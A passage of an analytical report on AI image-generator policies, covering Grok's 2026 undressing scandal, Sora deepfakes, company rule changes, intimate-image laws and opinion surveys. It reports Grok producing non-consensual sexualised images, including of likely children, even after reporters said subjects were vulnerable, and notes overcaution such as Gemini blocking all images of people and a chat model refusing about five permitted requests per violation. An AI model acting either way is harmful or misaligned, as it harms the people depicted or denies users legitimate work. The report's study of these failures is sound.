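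| Gemini, 2024 | Pictures of people allowed | It drew Nazi soldiers of several races | No people for about six months | Commercial exposure |

### Grok's rules before the scandal

xAI's January 2025 policy barred pornographic likenesses, the sexualisation of children, and violations of privacy or the right of publicity. It didn't mention undressing people. A fake nude of a classmate would clearly have broken it, but a picture that put her in a bikini was arguably not pornographic, so the company would have had to rely on the vaguer privacy rule.

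In July 2025, xAI released an image and video generator with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (Duong, 2026). xAI didn't complete a privacy assessment of the tool until March 2026, according to a summary of a Canadian investigation on the legal site Mondaq.

Other evidence suggests that the company was badly prepared. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. It also notes that X, the social network owned by xAI, had published three annual risk reports under EU law without assessing Grok. One of those reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

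### The images of New Year 2026

A user could make one of these images by replying to someone else's photograph on X, tagging Grok's account and asking it in a single sentence to change the person's clothes. Grok then posted the result in the same public thread. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person who tagged Grok hadn't written the original post.

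According to Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, the detection company Copyleaks believes the trend began when adult performers asked Grok for sexual pictures of themselves. Other users then realised that the same requests worked on photographs of anyone. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before.

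Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find images of women and judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample and scaled up the result. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh analysed a single day's images.

| Analysis | Images examined | Period | Sexualised images |
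|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | 1–7 January | At least 41%, or 1.8 million, showing women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December–8 January | About 65%, or 3 million, showing anyone |
| Genevieve Oh | One day's posts | Early January | 85%, or 6,700 an hour |

The first two totals differ partly because Conger and colleagues counted only women and meant their estimate to be conservative. Neither total separates consensual from non-consensual images. The Center counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, which would include Musk's bikini picture and performers' pictures of themselves. But many of the requests were replies to other people's posts, so a large share of the images were probably non-consensual. For comparison, Oh found that the five other leading websites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour.

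The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of 23,338, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, but the Center also counted images of children in swimwear, so some may not meet the legal definition. Bouchaud found that most of the worst examples involved teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with innocent requests. Men then replied with sexual requests, and Grok complied.

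Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) noted on 2 January that these images already appeared to break xAI's policy. The problem with the images of children was therefore enforcement, but for images of adults in bikinis, the written rule was also unclear.

Only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample showed recognised public figures. An opt-out form like OpenAI's would therefore have done little for most of the people affected, who had no reason to expect anyone to make such pictures of them.

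### Two rounds of restrictions

On 9 January, Grok announced that only paying subscribers could generate and edit images. The company would have their card details, which in theory made them easier to identify. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said the change merely turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service". Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Nolan that users could give false details and that the restriction did not change the model. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk and was among the victims, said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified.

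The restriction significantly reduced the number of images, but the depicted-person principle doesn't support it, because a subscriber wrongs the woman depicted just as much as a free user does. The restriction fits Musk's stated view that users who make illegal content should face the consequences.

Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. On 14 January, X announced two further limits, which Kapoor (2026) describes in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*. The first stopped Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", wherever the user was. The second stopped all users on X from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal".

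The second limit is unusually clear evidence that X was responding to legal exposure. The picture humiliates a woman just as much in a country without such a law, so a company trying to protect her would have no reason to apply the limit only in countries that have one. TechSpot reports that X said it was complying with a law against creating non-consensual deepfakes. Duong found a similar pattern in X's written rules. Late that month, X updated its guidelines with seven references to "content harmful to children" and links for complaints under Britain's Online Safety Act, apparently only in the version for Britain.

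Neither limit covered Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual content in private, according to Conger and colleagues. In February, Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, said the Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover images that a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service. It said it couldn't investigate illegal images created by the standalone Grok service.

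X therefore tightened the limits on the service that Ofcom could investigate and left the other much less restricted. But publicity could also explain this choice, because journalists could see what Grok posted on X but not what it made in private.

### Retests

The day after X's announcement, Matthews (2026) of *The Washington Times* reported that free users could still alter a picture on X by clicking an edit button instead of tagging Grok. Reporters at The Verge could still undress people in pictures. Bouchaud told *Wired* that he could upload a photograph to Grok's website and get back an image of the person in a bikini.

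A week later, Grok's account on X was ignoring most requests to put women in bikinis but still putting them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The company seems to have blocked bikinis, which had made the headlines, without addressing the objection that the women hadn't agreed to be undressed.

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* describes the most careful test, run by Reuters. Nine reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked it to show the people in sexual or humiliating poses, inventing stories in which the subjects hadn't consented. Grok kept making the pictures even after one reporter told it that a shy colleague would hate to be seen in a bikini, then that the colleague had been abused as a child, and finally that he had seen the pictures and was crying.

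In mid-January, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts from reporters (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the subject was vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the image to degrade the person. At the end of the month, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%), a drop that could easily be due to chance.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical prompts every time, and ChatGPT's responses cited the lack of consent. The warnings weren't enough to stop Grok, but the test had no matching set of requests with consent, so it can't show whether they made Grok any more cautious.

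By June, filters added since January seemed to have reduced undressing, researchers told *Wired*, and some users of deepfake forums were complaining about the tighter moderation. But *Wired* found dozens of highly sexualised images and videos on public Grok links, including photorealistic ones of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The companies removed the material after *Wired* asked about it.

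### Investigations, lawsuits and the new clause

The official investigations have moved much more slowly than the company:

| Authority | First formal step in 2026 | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Open in October, with no findings yet |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | 15 January | Found a violation on 11 June |
| California's attorney general | Investigation announced, 14 January | Ordered the companies to stop on 16 January; still investigating in early February |
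| European Commission | Order to preserve documents, 8 January | Opened an investigation on 26 January; undecided on 3 December |

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It tested Grok on X in February and March using accounts it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has since narrowed the case to illegal content, according to an October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, but this problem was not directly related to Grok, and X had fixed it.

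The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that the companies had launched the image tool without proper safeguards. The Commissioner recommended that X suspend Grok until it had comprehensive safeguards, but can't force it to (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). The companies disputed the findings.

The private lawsuits may matter more. St. Clair sued xAI on 15 January, arguing that Grok is a defective product. American law generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but a product claim may avoid this protection because it concerns the company's own design. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, alleging that she broke X's user agreement by suing in New York.

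An anonymous woman filed a class action against xAI on 23 January. She had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed and found the next day that Grok had turned it into a bikini picture, which stayed up for three days. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports her allegation that xAI, unlike its competitors, failed to remove sexual material from its training data. In the Netherlands, Offlimits (2026), which works against online abuse, issued a writ against xAI and X in February. By May, SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, was telling potential investors that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities tied to Grok.

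The current policy of SpaceXSI, dated 14 August 2026, contains the explicit nudification clause that the January 2025 text lacked. The tracking site ConductAtlas first captured the clause on 12 July, so the company seems to have added it by then. The current policy also omits the 2025 statement that users were free to use the service "as you see fit", subject to some limits.

The clause follows the depicted-person principle more closely than the January restrictions did, because it protects people wherever they live and covers private images as well as public ones. The company kept its adult modes, although it had warned investors that they carried "heightened risks", including reputational harm. If it had been trying to avoid offence, it would presumably have dropped them. But legal exposure explains why it acted when it did, and a clear ban also helps the company blame users for whatever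 its filters miss.

### Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora

When OpenAI launched its Sora video app in the autumn of 2025, it let users depict historical figures without anyone's permission. Within three weeks, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. robbing a grocery store, fleeing the police and making racist remarks had spread across social media, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. His daughter Bernice King asked people to stop. Users had also been sending Zelda Williams videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams, and she too asked people to stop.

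On 16 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had halted depictions of him. OpenAI acknowledged "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but concluded that "public figures and their families should ultimately have control" over how people use their likeness. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes the halt as a pause.

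The depicted-person principle, if it also covers the family, explains this change better than the deception principle does. The family can be hurt even if King cannot, and Zelda Williams complained about this kind of hurt. The deception principle can't explain why the new rule depends on whether an estate objects, since a fake video is equally deceptive either way.

Legal risk may also have influenced OpenAI. In California, heirs control the commercial use of a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death. Georgia, where King lived, has recognised a similar right since 1982, when its supreme court ruled for his estate against a company selling plastic busts of him. But these laws were decades old when Sora launched, and OpenAI allowed the videos anyway. The complaints seem to have led it to reassess a risk it had already accepted.

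One drawback of the new rule is that an estate can object to good work as well as bad. King's estate had licensed the film rights to his speeches elsewhere, so the makers of the 2014 film *Selma* had to write new speeches that sounded like his. That dispute involved copyright, but control over his likeness could similarly prevent a respectful reconstruction of a march. The rule also doesn't protect a dead person whose relatives don't know about the videos. If OpenAI believed that families should have control, requiring their permission in advance would have been more consistent.

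### The agreement with performers

Four days after the announcement about King, OpenAI issued a joint statement with the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, two large talent agencies and the actor Bryan Cranston. Cranston's face and voice had appeared in Sora videos without his agreement. OpenAI expressed regret and promised stronger safeguards.

Sora was already supposed to require living people to opt in, so the agreement mostly concerned enforcement. The parties also committed to supporting the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would give Americans a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Supporting the bill may have suited OpenAI commercially, since it would force competitors to ask for permission too.

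According to OpenAI, by March 2026 people who registered their likeness with Sora could choose stricter settings that limited major changes to their appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. These settings reflect the depicted-person principle unusually well because they cover even humiliating videos that nobody would mistake for real. People who have died can't register to use them.

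### Stability AI and Google

Stability AI's ban on sexual acts took effect on 31 July 2025, and no scandal comparable to Grok's seems to have prompted it. The company is based in London, and six days earlier Britain had begun requiring online services to protect children from pornography. But those rules don't obviously require the developer of an image model to stop adults from making erotica.

There were commercial pressures too. That same month, the video game store Steam had tightened its rules on adult games to satisfy payment companies. Stability AI had also become more dependent on corporate partners such as the advertising group WPP, which had invested in it in March. Such partners may not want to be associated with pornography. Any of these pressures might have influenced the ban, but we can't tell which did from the timing alone.

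Google's case was much more public. In February 2024, users found that Gemini drew German soldiers from the Second World War and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company said it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the system had also become far more cautious than intended.

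Google brought back pictures of people in late August, at first for paying subscribers. It still excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people, but by October 2025 the Tow Center could get a realistic picture of Donald Trump from Gemini.

Google's pause on images of people does not follow from any of the moral principles. Because the system had depicted soldiers inaccurately, a user could not make a picture of an invented woman in a garden, which would have been neither inaccurate nor harmful. Google probably wanted to end an embarrassing story quickly, and blocking all images of people was easier than repairing the model.

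### The laws on intimate images

The American Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to run a removal process and take down such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act covers nudity and explicit sexual conduct, so most of Grok's bikini pictures probably fall outside it. Reuters avoided requesting the kind of images the Act covers.

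Baldocchi points out that the Act gives victims no right to damages. The DEFIANCE Act, which the Senate passed unanimously in January 2026, would let them claim $150,000 to $250,000 from individuals who knowingly make or distribute the images. Victims would still need an argument like St. Clair's to hold the developer responsible.

British law goes further in one respect. It was already illegal to share an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to threaten to, and AI-generated images counted. Since 6 February 2026, it has also been illegal to create such an image or ask someone else to, even if the user never shows it to anyone. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

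The EU has focused on the tools through its AI Act, which regulates AI systems and the companies that supply them. An amendment in force since July added a ban on AI nudification apps. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, and the Commission still hasn't decided whether X broke that law. She has a point about X, but the Act mainly covers platforms and search engines. The new ban also covers separate websites that digitally undress people and send the picture only to the customer, which the Act might not cover.

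### Which came first?

Several company rules are older than these laws, and others came soon after legal pressure:

| Company rule | Relevant law | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Google's ban on facilitating non-consensual intimate imagery, December 2024 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Rule first |
| xAI's ban on pornographic likenesses, by January 2025 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Rule first |
| OpenAI's safeguards against sexual deepfakes, March 2025 | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | Rule first |
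| Stability AI's ban on sexual acts, July 2025 | British child-safety duties, July 2025 | Law first, by six days |
| X's limits on Grok, January 2026 | British offence of creating intimate images, February 2026 | Rule first, by about three weeks |
| SpaceXSI's nudification clause, by July 2026 | British offence, February 2026; EU ban, December 2026 | Between the two |

The first three rows suggest that companies don't ban sexual deepfakes only because legislators make them. However, many American states had their own laws on such images by then, and companies could already see that Congress was interested. The fifth row shows why dates can mislead. X acted before the British offence took effect, but it limited some images only where they were illegal, which suggests that it took the law into account.

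The laws also don't explain many of the companies' rules. No US federal law required OpenAI to refuse the Reuters reporters' bikini requests, and xAI had much looser filters under the same federal law.

### How often does pressure work?

These cases can't show how often a scandal or complaint changes a company's rules, because they became well known partly because the rules changed. If companies ignored ninety complaints and acted on ten, and newspapers covered mainly those ten, pressure would seem to work nearly every time. Photographers have asked Adobe to relax its restrictions on editing nudes, so far without success, but most failed complaints probably leave no public record.

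Even when a rule changed, it is hard to tell which pressure caused the change. In the second week of January 2026, X faced blocks in two countries, new investigations in Britain and California, and demands from three American senators that Apple and Google remove it from their app stores. The company might have given in to any or all of these. It might also have already planned some of the changes, as Stability AI may have.

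A better study would start from a full record of rule changes and check what preceded each one. It would also need a list of scandals and complaints that led to no rule change. Projects such as Open Terms Archive, for which Duong writes, already save dated versions of companies' terms. But X announced its January limits on Grok in a post by its safety team, so a researcher who compared only the published policies could have missed them.

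## Surveys of what people think should be allowed

Companies hear mostly from people angry enough to complain, but surveys reach a wider group. Public opinion is relevant because some providers appeal to it. Midjourney wants its platform to be welcoming to "the broadest number of users", and Google wants Gemini to avoid causing offence. Surveys can also help distinguish between the candidate principles, because researchers can change one detail of a hypothetical image and see whether people still object.

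### Two polls taken during the Grok scandal

On 8–10 January 2026, while the Grok pictures were in the news, YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) asked 1,133 American adults whether publicly available AI tools "should or should not be allowed" to do each of 15 things. YouGov also put these uses to the British public. These are the shares who said that AI tools should not be allowed to produce each kind of content:

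| Content | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic images of public figures | 63% | 72% |
| "Undressed" images of real adults, without nudity | 80% | 87% |
| Instructions for making weapons | 81% | 92–97% |
| Hate speech against protected groups | 84% | 92–97% |
| Sexually explicit content of real adults without consent | 89% | 92–97% |
| "Undressed" images of children, without nudity | 90% | 96% |
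| Sexually explicit content of children | 92% | 92–97% |

Most of these answers match the common rules. The question about undressing adults is the most informative, because it covered only pictures in underwear, lingerie or bikinis and did not mention consent. Americans opposed such pictures almost as strongly as explicit ones made without consent. Most people therefore seem to draw the line at undressing someone, as SpaceXSI's current clause does, rather than at nudity, where the Take It Down Act roughly draws it.

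Only 18% of Americans and 12% of Britons would allow realistic images of public figures, but Google's and Adobe's policies mostly allow them, and Gemini was readily generating images of politicians by late 2025. OpenAI's likeness clause is closer to public opinion because it requires consent for a convincing picture. Among Americans, 27% of men would allow realistic images of public figures, compared with 10% of women.

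Some of this opposition probably reflects a general distrust of AI. In the same American poll, 54% said that AI tools should not be allowed to provide medical information, even without a diagnosis, and 49% said the same of personalised legal advice. The 63% who opposed realistic images of public figures are therefore weaker evidence of an objection to those images in particular. YouGov also didn't ask about invented adults, gore or copyrighted characters, so the poll can't show whether the public supports Midjourney's restriction on images of severed limbs.

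### What makes a fake unacceptable

To find out which details matter, *Violation of my body* (Brigham, Wei and colleagues, 2024) asked 315 Americans to imagine that someone had used AI to make a video of them without their knowledge. The maker was either a stranger or an intimate partner. The video showed the respondent performing a sexual act, playing a sport or saying something, and its purpose was to harm the respondent, to entertain or to give the maker sexual pleasure. Each respondent rated three of the 18 possible combinations.

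The respondents had not consented in any of the scenarios, but their reactions varied widely. When a partner made the video for entertainment, only 32% found it unacceptable to be shown playing a sport, but 45% found it unacceptable to be shown saying something. One respondent worried about a stranger making a video of them speaking, because "whatever they have me saying could be used against me". At least 82% found each sexual scenario unacceptable, with the lowest figure for a partner making the video for sexual pleasure.

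Brigham and colleagues found that purpose also mattered. Respondents were much more accepting of videos made for entertainment than of videos made to harm them, and they were no more lenient toward a partner who meant harm than toward a stranger. Sports videos became much less acceptable when the maker wanted them for sexual pleasure, even though the video might be the same. An image generator usually can't tell these cases apart, so no filter could follow public opinion closely.

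Respondents most often cited a lack of consent when explaining why a video was unacceptable, and a lack of harm when explaining why one was acceptable. The depicted-person principle can accommodate both reasons, but a strict consent rule can't. For example, under OpenAI's consent rule for uploaded photographs, a woman needs her husband's permission to turn a snapshot of him into a picture of him winning Wimbledon, even though most respondents would probably not have minded being depicted that way.

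The individual percentages are rough because only about 52 people rated each scenario (315 people rated three each). The 32%, for example, could easily be off by 13 percentage points in either direction. But the difference between the sports video and the sexual one is far too large to be chance.

### Does a label remove the objection?

*Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021) tested whether labelling a deepfake as fictional made it seem less wrong to a representative sample of American adults. The label did not make pornographic deepfakes seem any less wrong, which suggests that people don't object to them only because they might deceive someone. Non-pornographic deepfakes seemed substantially less wrong when they were labelled, and also when defamatory conduct, such as illegal drug use, was removed.

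This is some of the best evidence that people apply different principles to different images. They care a great deal about whether an ordinary fake could mislead anyone, as the deception principle predicts, but they object to sexual fakes on behalf of the person shown, whether or not anyone believes the picture. OpenAI's likeness clause and its ban on non-consensual intimate content differ in the same way.

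The survey by Brigham and colleagues counts against another possible explanation for the result on pornography, that people simply find it offensive whether or not it is labeled. Among the 154 respondents who rated a sexual video made by a partner, 116 said it was totally acceptable for couples to make real intimate images by agreement, and none said it was totally acceptable for a partner to make a fake one without asking. Most of them therefore objected to the missing agreement rather than to the sexual content itself.

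A label may also protect politicians less than people assume. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some of the Americans watched an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. If that holds for still pictures, Google's rule, which allows impersonation when the user discloses it, does not prevent all of the harm.

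### Making, sharing and looking

Companies have to decide whether to make an image before they know whether the user will share it. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025) asked 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia separate questions about making and sharing sexualized deepfakes (*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*). Each participant saw one AI-generated nude of a person who doesn't exist and was asked to imagine that someone had taken a real person's clothed photograph from social media, used an app to remove the clothes and posted the result.

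On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the harm to a female victim at 4.17 for making the image and 4.22 for sharing it. The hypothetical image had already gone online, so the similar scores don't show that people consider private images just as harmful. The scenarios in *Violation of my body* did allow for videos that stayed private, and most respondents still rejected sexual ones. One respondent who disagreed wrote of a partner's video, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok".

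*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024), whose first author works at Google, reports the largest of these surveys. In 2023, 16,693 adults in ten countries rated whether various acts should be crimes, from −2 (definitely not) to 2 (definitely). On average, they leaned towards making every act a crime, even viewing deepfake pornography, which they judged least harshly. Sharing it scored 0.68 points higher than viewing it. Paying someone to make it scored 0.33 points higher than making it oneself, and Umbach and colleagues suggest this is because paying looks like a sign of malice. This finding is awkward for companies that sell subscriptions to image generators, because a customer who uses one to make deepfake pornography pays for the tool but makes the images themselves.

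Fame made almost no difference in that survey. Paying for deepfake pornography scored only 0.03 points lower when it showed a celebrity than when it showed an ordinary person. But a smaller British experiment, with 290 participants, found that people judged sexual deepfakes of celebrities to be less harmful and less criminal. The studies' different designs may explain the disagreement. Each British participant read about a single victim, either famous or not, according to PsyPost (2022). Umbach and colleagues asked the same people about both kinds of victim, and people who see both questions together may feel obliged to answer them alike. The providers' bans on non-consensual sexual images make no exception for celebrities, which fits the larger survey better.

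### People who have been depicted

In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them. In the interview study *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026), one participant describes using an AI app with her boyfriend to make "fun intimate videos" that showed them kissing and hugging. After they separated and she married someone else, he sent the videos to her husband, and she was terrified that this would lead to a divorce.

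She had agreed to the videos, so a consent rule would have allowed the app to make them. The videos also seem to have been fairly tame. Participants in the study overwhelmingly rejected the idea of deepfakes as harmless fun, because a picture made as a joke can resurface years later. They were much more cautious than the Americans who didn't mind a partner's sports video, perhaps because a leaked picture can do a woman more harm in Bangladesh.

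*Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts by victims, perpetrators and bystanders, found accounts of emotional and psychological harm and damaged relationships. Other users often offered support, but some played down the harm or were fascinated by the technology. In Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, respondents overwhelmingly recognised deepfake nudes as abuse that harms the person shown.

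Perceptions of harm can also be biased. American participants in the study by Eaton and colleagues rated making a fake nude as less harmful to a Black woman (3.78) than to an East Asian woman (4.05) or a white woman (4.11), even though the three pictures used the same body with different skin tones. A company that based its rules on what the public considers harmful would therefore risk giving some people less protection for no good reason.

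### Politicians, flags and religion

The Future of Free Speech (2025), an American think tank, surveyed 33 countries in October 2024 and found widespread scepticism about using AI to generate offensive content. Respondents were most sceptical about deepfakes of politicians. *People want AI regulation — but they don’t trust the regulators*, a FIRE essay by the think tank's director, Jacob Mchangama, reports that no more than 38% of respondents in any country approved of them. In every country, fewer than half supported letting AI generate content that might insult the national flag or offend religious beliefs.

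People object partly to the use of AI itself. Latham quotes Mchangama as saying that most Americans would allow people to insult the flag, but far fewer would allow them to do it with AI-generated content. None of the six candidate principles explains that difference very well, since a burning flag is equally offensive whether a person or a machine draws it. People may expect AI to produce many more insults, or they may just dislike AI.

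OpenAI lists religious satire among the subjects its filters guard against, which is closer to these opinions than to Jang's argument for fewer refusals. Jang didn't want staff to impose their own discomfort on users, but if most users share that discomfort, the company could claim to be following their views. However, satire often targets what most people hold dear, so a rule based on majority opinion would most restrict the jokes that offend the majority.

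### What artists want

Professional artists' opposition to image generators goes beyond the debate over styles. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professional visual artists. Most strongly opposed using generative AI at all, and they reported added stress and fewer job opportunities.

Artists are much less united on who owns a style than on whether developers should disclose their training data. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports that about 44% of 252 artists agreed that AI artwork in their style should be considered their property, while 36% disagreed and the rest were neutral. 81% wanted developers to disclose in detail what art they use for training. The artists were also divided about payment. The most common answer, from 22%, was that they would want no compensation as long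 as nobody used the work for profit, and another 20% would donate their work freely.

OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists therefore gives artists only part of what they want. It stops users from imitating an illustrator by name, but it doesn't reveal whether OpenAI trained on her pictures or stop a client from replacing her with a generic image. *Glaze* (2023), which introduced a tool to protect artists from imitation, found similar concerns in an earlier survey. Most participants were significantly concerned that companies had collected their work without permission or payment, and 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. Artists' community groups distributed that survey, so it probably attracted people who were already worried.

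### From disapproval to a ban

Ipsos' *Social media polling January 2026* (2026) asked 1,088 British adults about several responses to AI tools that undress people in images. Of those surveyed, 77% supported making it illegal to create or request such images, and 73% supported large fines for social media companies that let users share them. Even banning those platforms from Britain had 67% support. The question described the recent abuse before asking what the government should do, which may have raised all three figures.

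Survey results depend heavily on wording. *Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,700 people in England and Wales for the police. About a quarter were neutral about making, watching, sharing or selling a sexual deepfake of someone who hadn't consented, or saw nothing legally or morally wrong with it. A few weeks later, YouGov found that only 5% of Britons favoured allowing AI tools to undress adults. The Grok scandal, which came between the two surveys, may explain some of the difference, but the larger figure also includes people who gave neutral answers and don't necessarily approve.

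Americans are more reluctant to involve the government when the content is political. In a May 2025 poll for FIRE, a free-speech group, 60% of voters said that AI-generated content was a greater threat to elections than government regulation of it. But according to FIRE's *Voters strongly support prioritizing freedom of speech in potential AI regulation* (2025), 47% put protecting free speech in politics first, even if some deceptive content gets through, while 41% thought it more important to protect people from misinformation. The lead is small, and the sponsor has an interest in the result. The poll was also about laws rather than company policies, and someone who opposes a law against fake pictures of senators may still accept ChatGPT refusing to make them.

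Americans seem to want a remedy once a fake is online. In a 2025 Boston University survey (*Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds*), 80% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats agreed that platforms should have to remove unauthorised deepfakes, just as they would remove copyrighted music. Removing an image after a complaint is less restrictive than refusing to generate it, and leaves more room for satire that nobody objects to.

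The YouGov and Ipsos questions also didn't mention that enforcement can block permitted requests. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, when the chat model could refuse requests, it turned away about five permitted ones for every violation it stopped. Someone who wants AI tools to refuse hate speech might accept that, or might change their mind on learning that a history teacher could be refused a diagram of a Nazi flag.

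## Do the candidate principles explain the rules?

A good principle should explain hard cases as well as easy ones. The table below applies each of the six candidates separately to nine requests an adult might make in a private chat. "Refuse" means the principle gives a good reason to refuse, and "allow" means it doesn't. A dagger (†) marks a prediction that differs from the typical rule.

| Request | Depicted person | Uplift | Deception | Offence | Property | Exposure | Typical rule |
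|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic nude of an invented adult | Allow† | Allow† | Allow† | Refuse | Allow† | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gory fantasy battle | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse† | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Swastika in a textbook | Allow | Allow | Allow | Unclear | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Famous cartoon character on a child's birthday card | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse | Refuse | No clear rule |
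| Realistic but invented handshake between a politician and a fraudster | Refuse | Allow† | Refuse | Allow† | Allow† | Refuse | Refuse |
| Landscape in a living artist's style | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse† | Allow | Allow, except at OpenAI |
| Religious satire | Allow† | Allow† | Allow† | Refuse | Allow† | Unclear | Refuse, at least at OpenAI |
| Realistic picture of a dead celebrity at a wedding | Unclear | Allow | Refuse† | Allow | Refuse† | Unclear | Allow until the family objects |
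| Labelled plan for a home-made gun | Allow† | Refuse | Allow† | Allow† | Allow† | Refuse | Refuse |

The last column simplifies a lot. Midjourney refuses the battle image, SpaceXSI does not generally ban the nude, and Google and Adobe mostly allow the handshake picture if nobody uses it to deceive. The birthday card has no clear rule because most policies ban only infringement, and it is uncertain whether one card for a child infringes anything. For the dead celebrity, the depicted-person principle gives no clear answer because philosophers disagree about whether anyone can wrong the dead. Fake videos on Sora distressed several families, but their distress isn't harm to the person depicted.

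None of the five moral principles predicts every case correctly. Property does worst, with six wrong predictions, mostly because it doesn't apply to nudity, politicians or guns. Refusing whenever any one of the principles gives a reason to doesn't match the rules either. Offence is the only moral reason to refuse the nude, so it must sometimes be enough on its own. But offence is also a reason to refuse the gory battle, which most companies allow.

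Legal and commercial exposure makes no wrong predictions, but it is also the easiest principle to fit to the rules in hindsight. If most companies had allowed the nude, a sceptic could have explained that by the number of customers who would pay for it.

### Mill on harm and Feinberg on offence

The idea that only harm justifies a ban goes back to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. In his view, the harm that words do depends on circumstances. A newspaper may print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but the state may punish someone who shouts it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. OpenAI's 2025 rule on swastikas also depends on context.

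It is hard to see how Mill could have justified refusing the erotic nude. He accepted that society may stop indecent acts in public, but the chat is private. However, he was mainly worried about compulsion, and a company that refuses a request doesn't compel anyone. The user can draw the image or go to a competitor. His argument applies to companies only to the extent that a few of them control what most people can make.

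The American philosopher Joel Feinberg thought the law may sometimes protect people from offence as well as harm. In *Offense to Others* (1985), he asks readers to imagine a bus on which the other passengers do one disgusting thing after another. The case for a ban is stronger when the offence is intense and hard to avoid. It is weaker when the viewers knew what to expect, or when the conduct is valuable and people can't easily do it elsewhere.

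By these standards, Midjourney has a decent case for keeping severed limbs out of its public gallery, but a much weaker one for banning them in private images, where the only viewer asked for the picture. Feinberg also didn't think that people's offence at merely knowing something happens in private could justify criminal punishment.

### A sexual deepfake that nobody else will see

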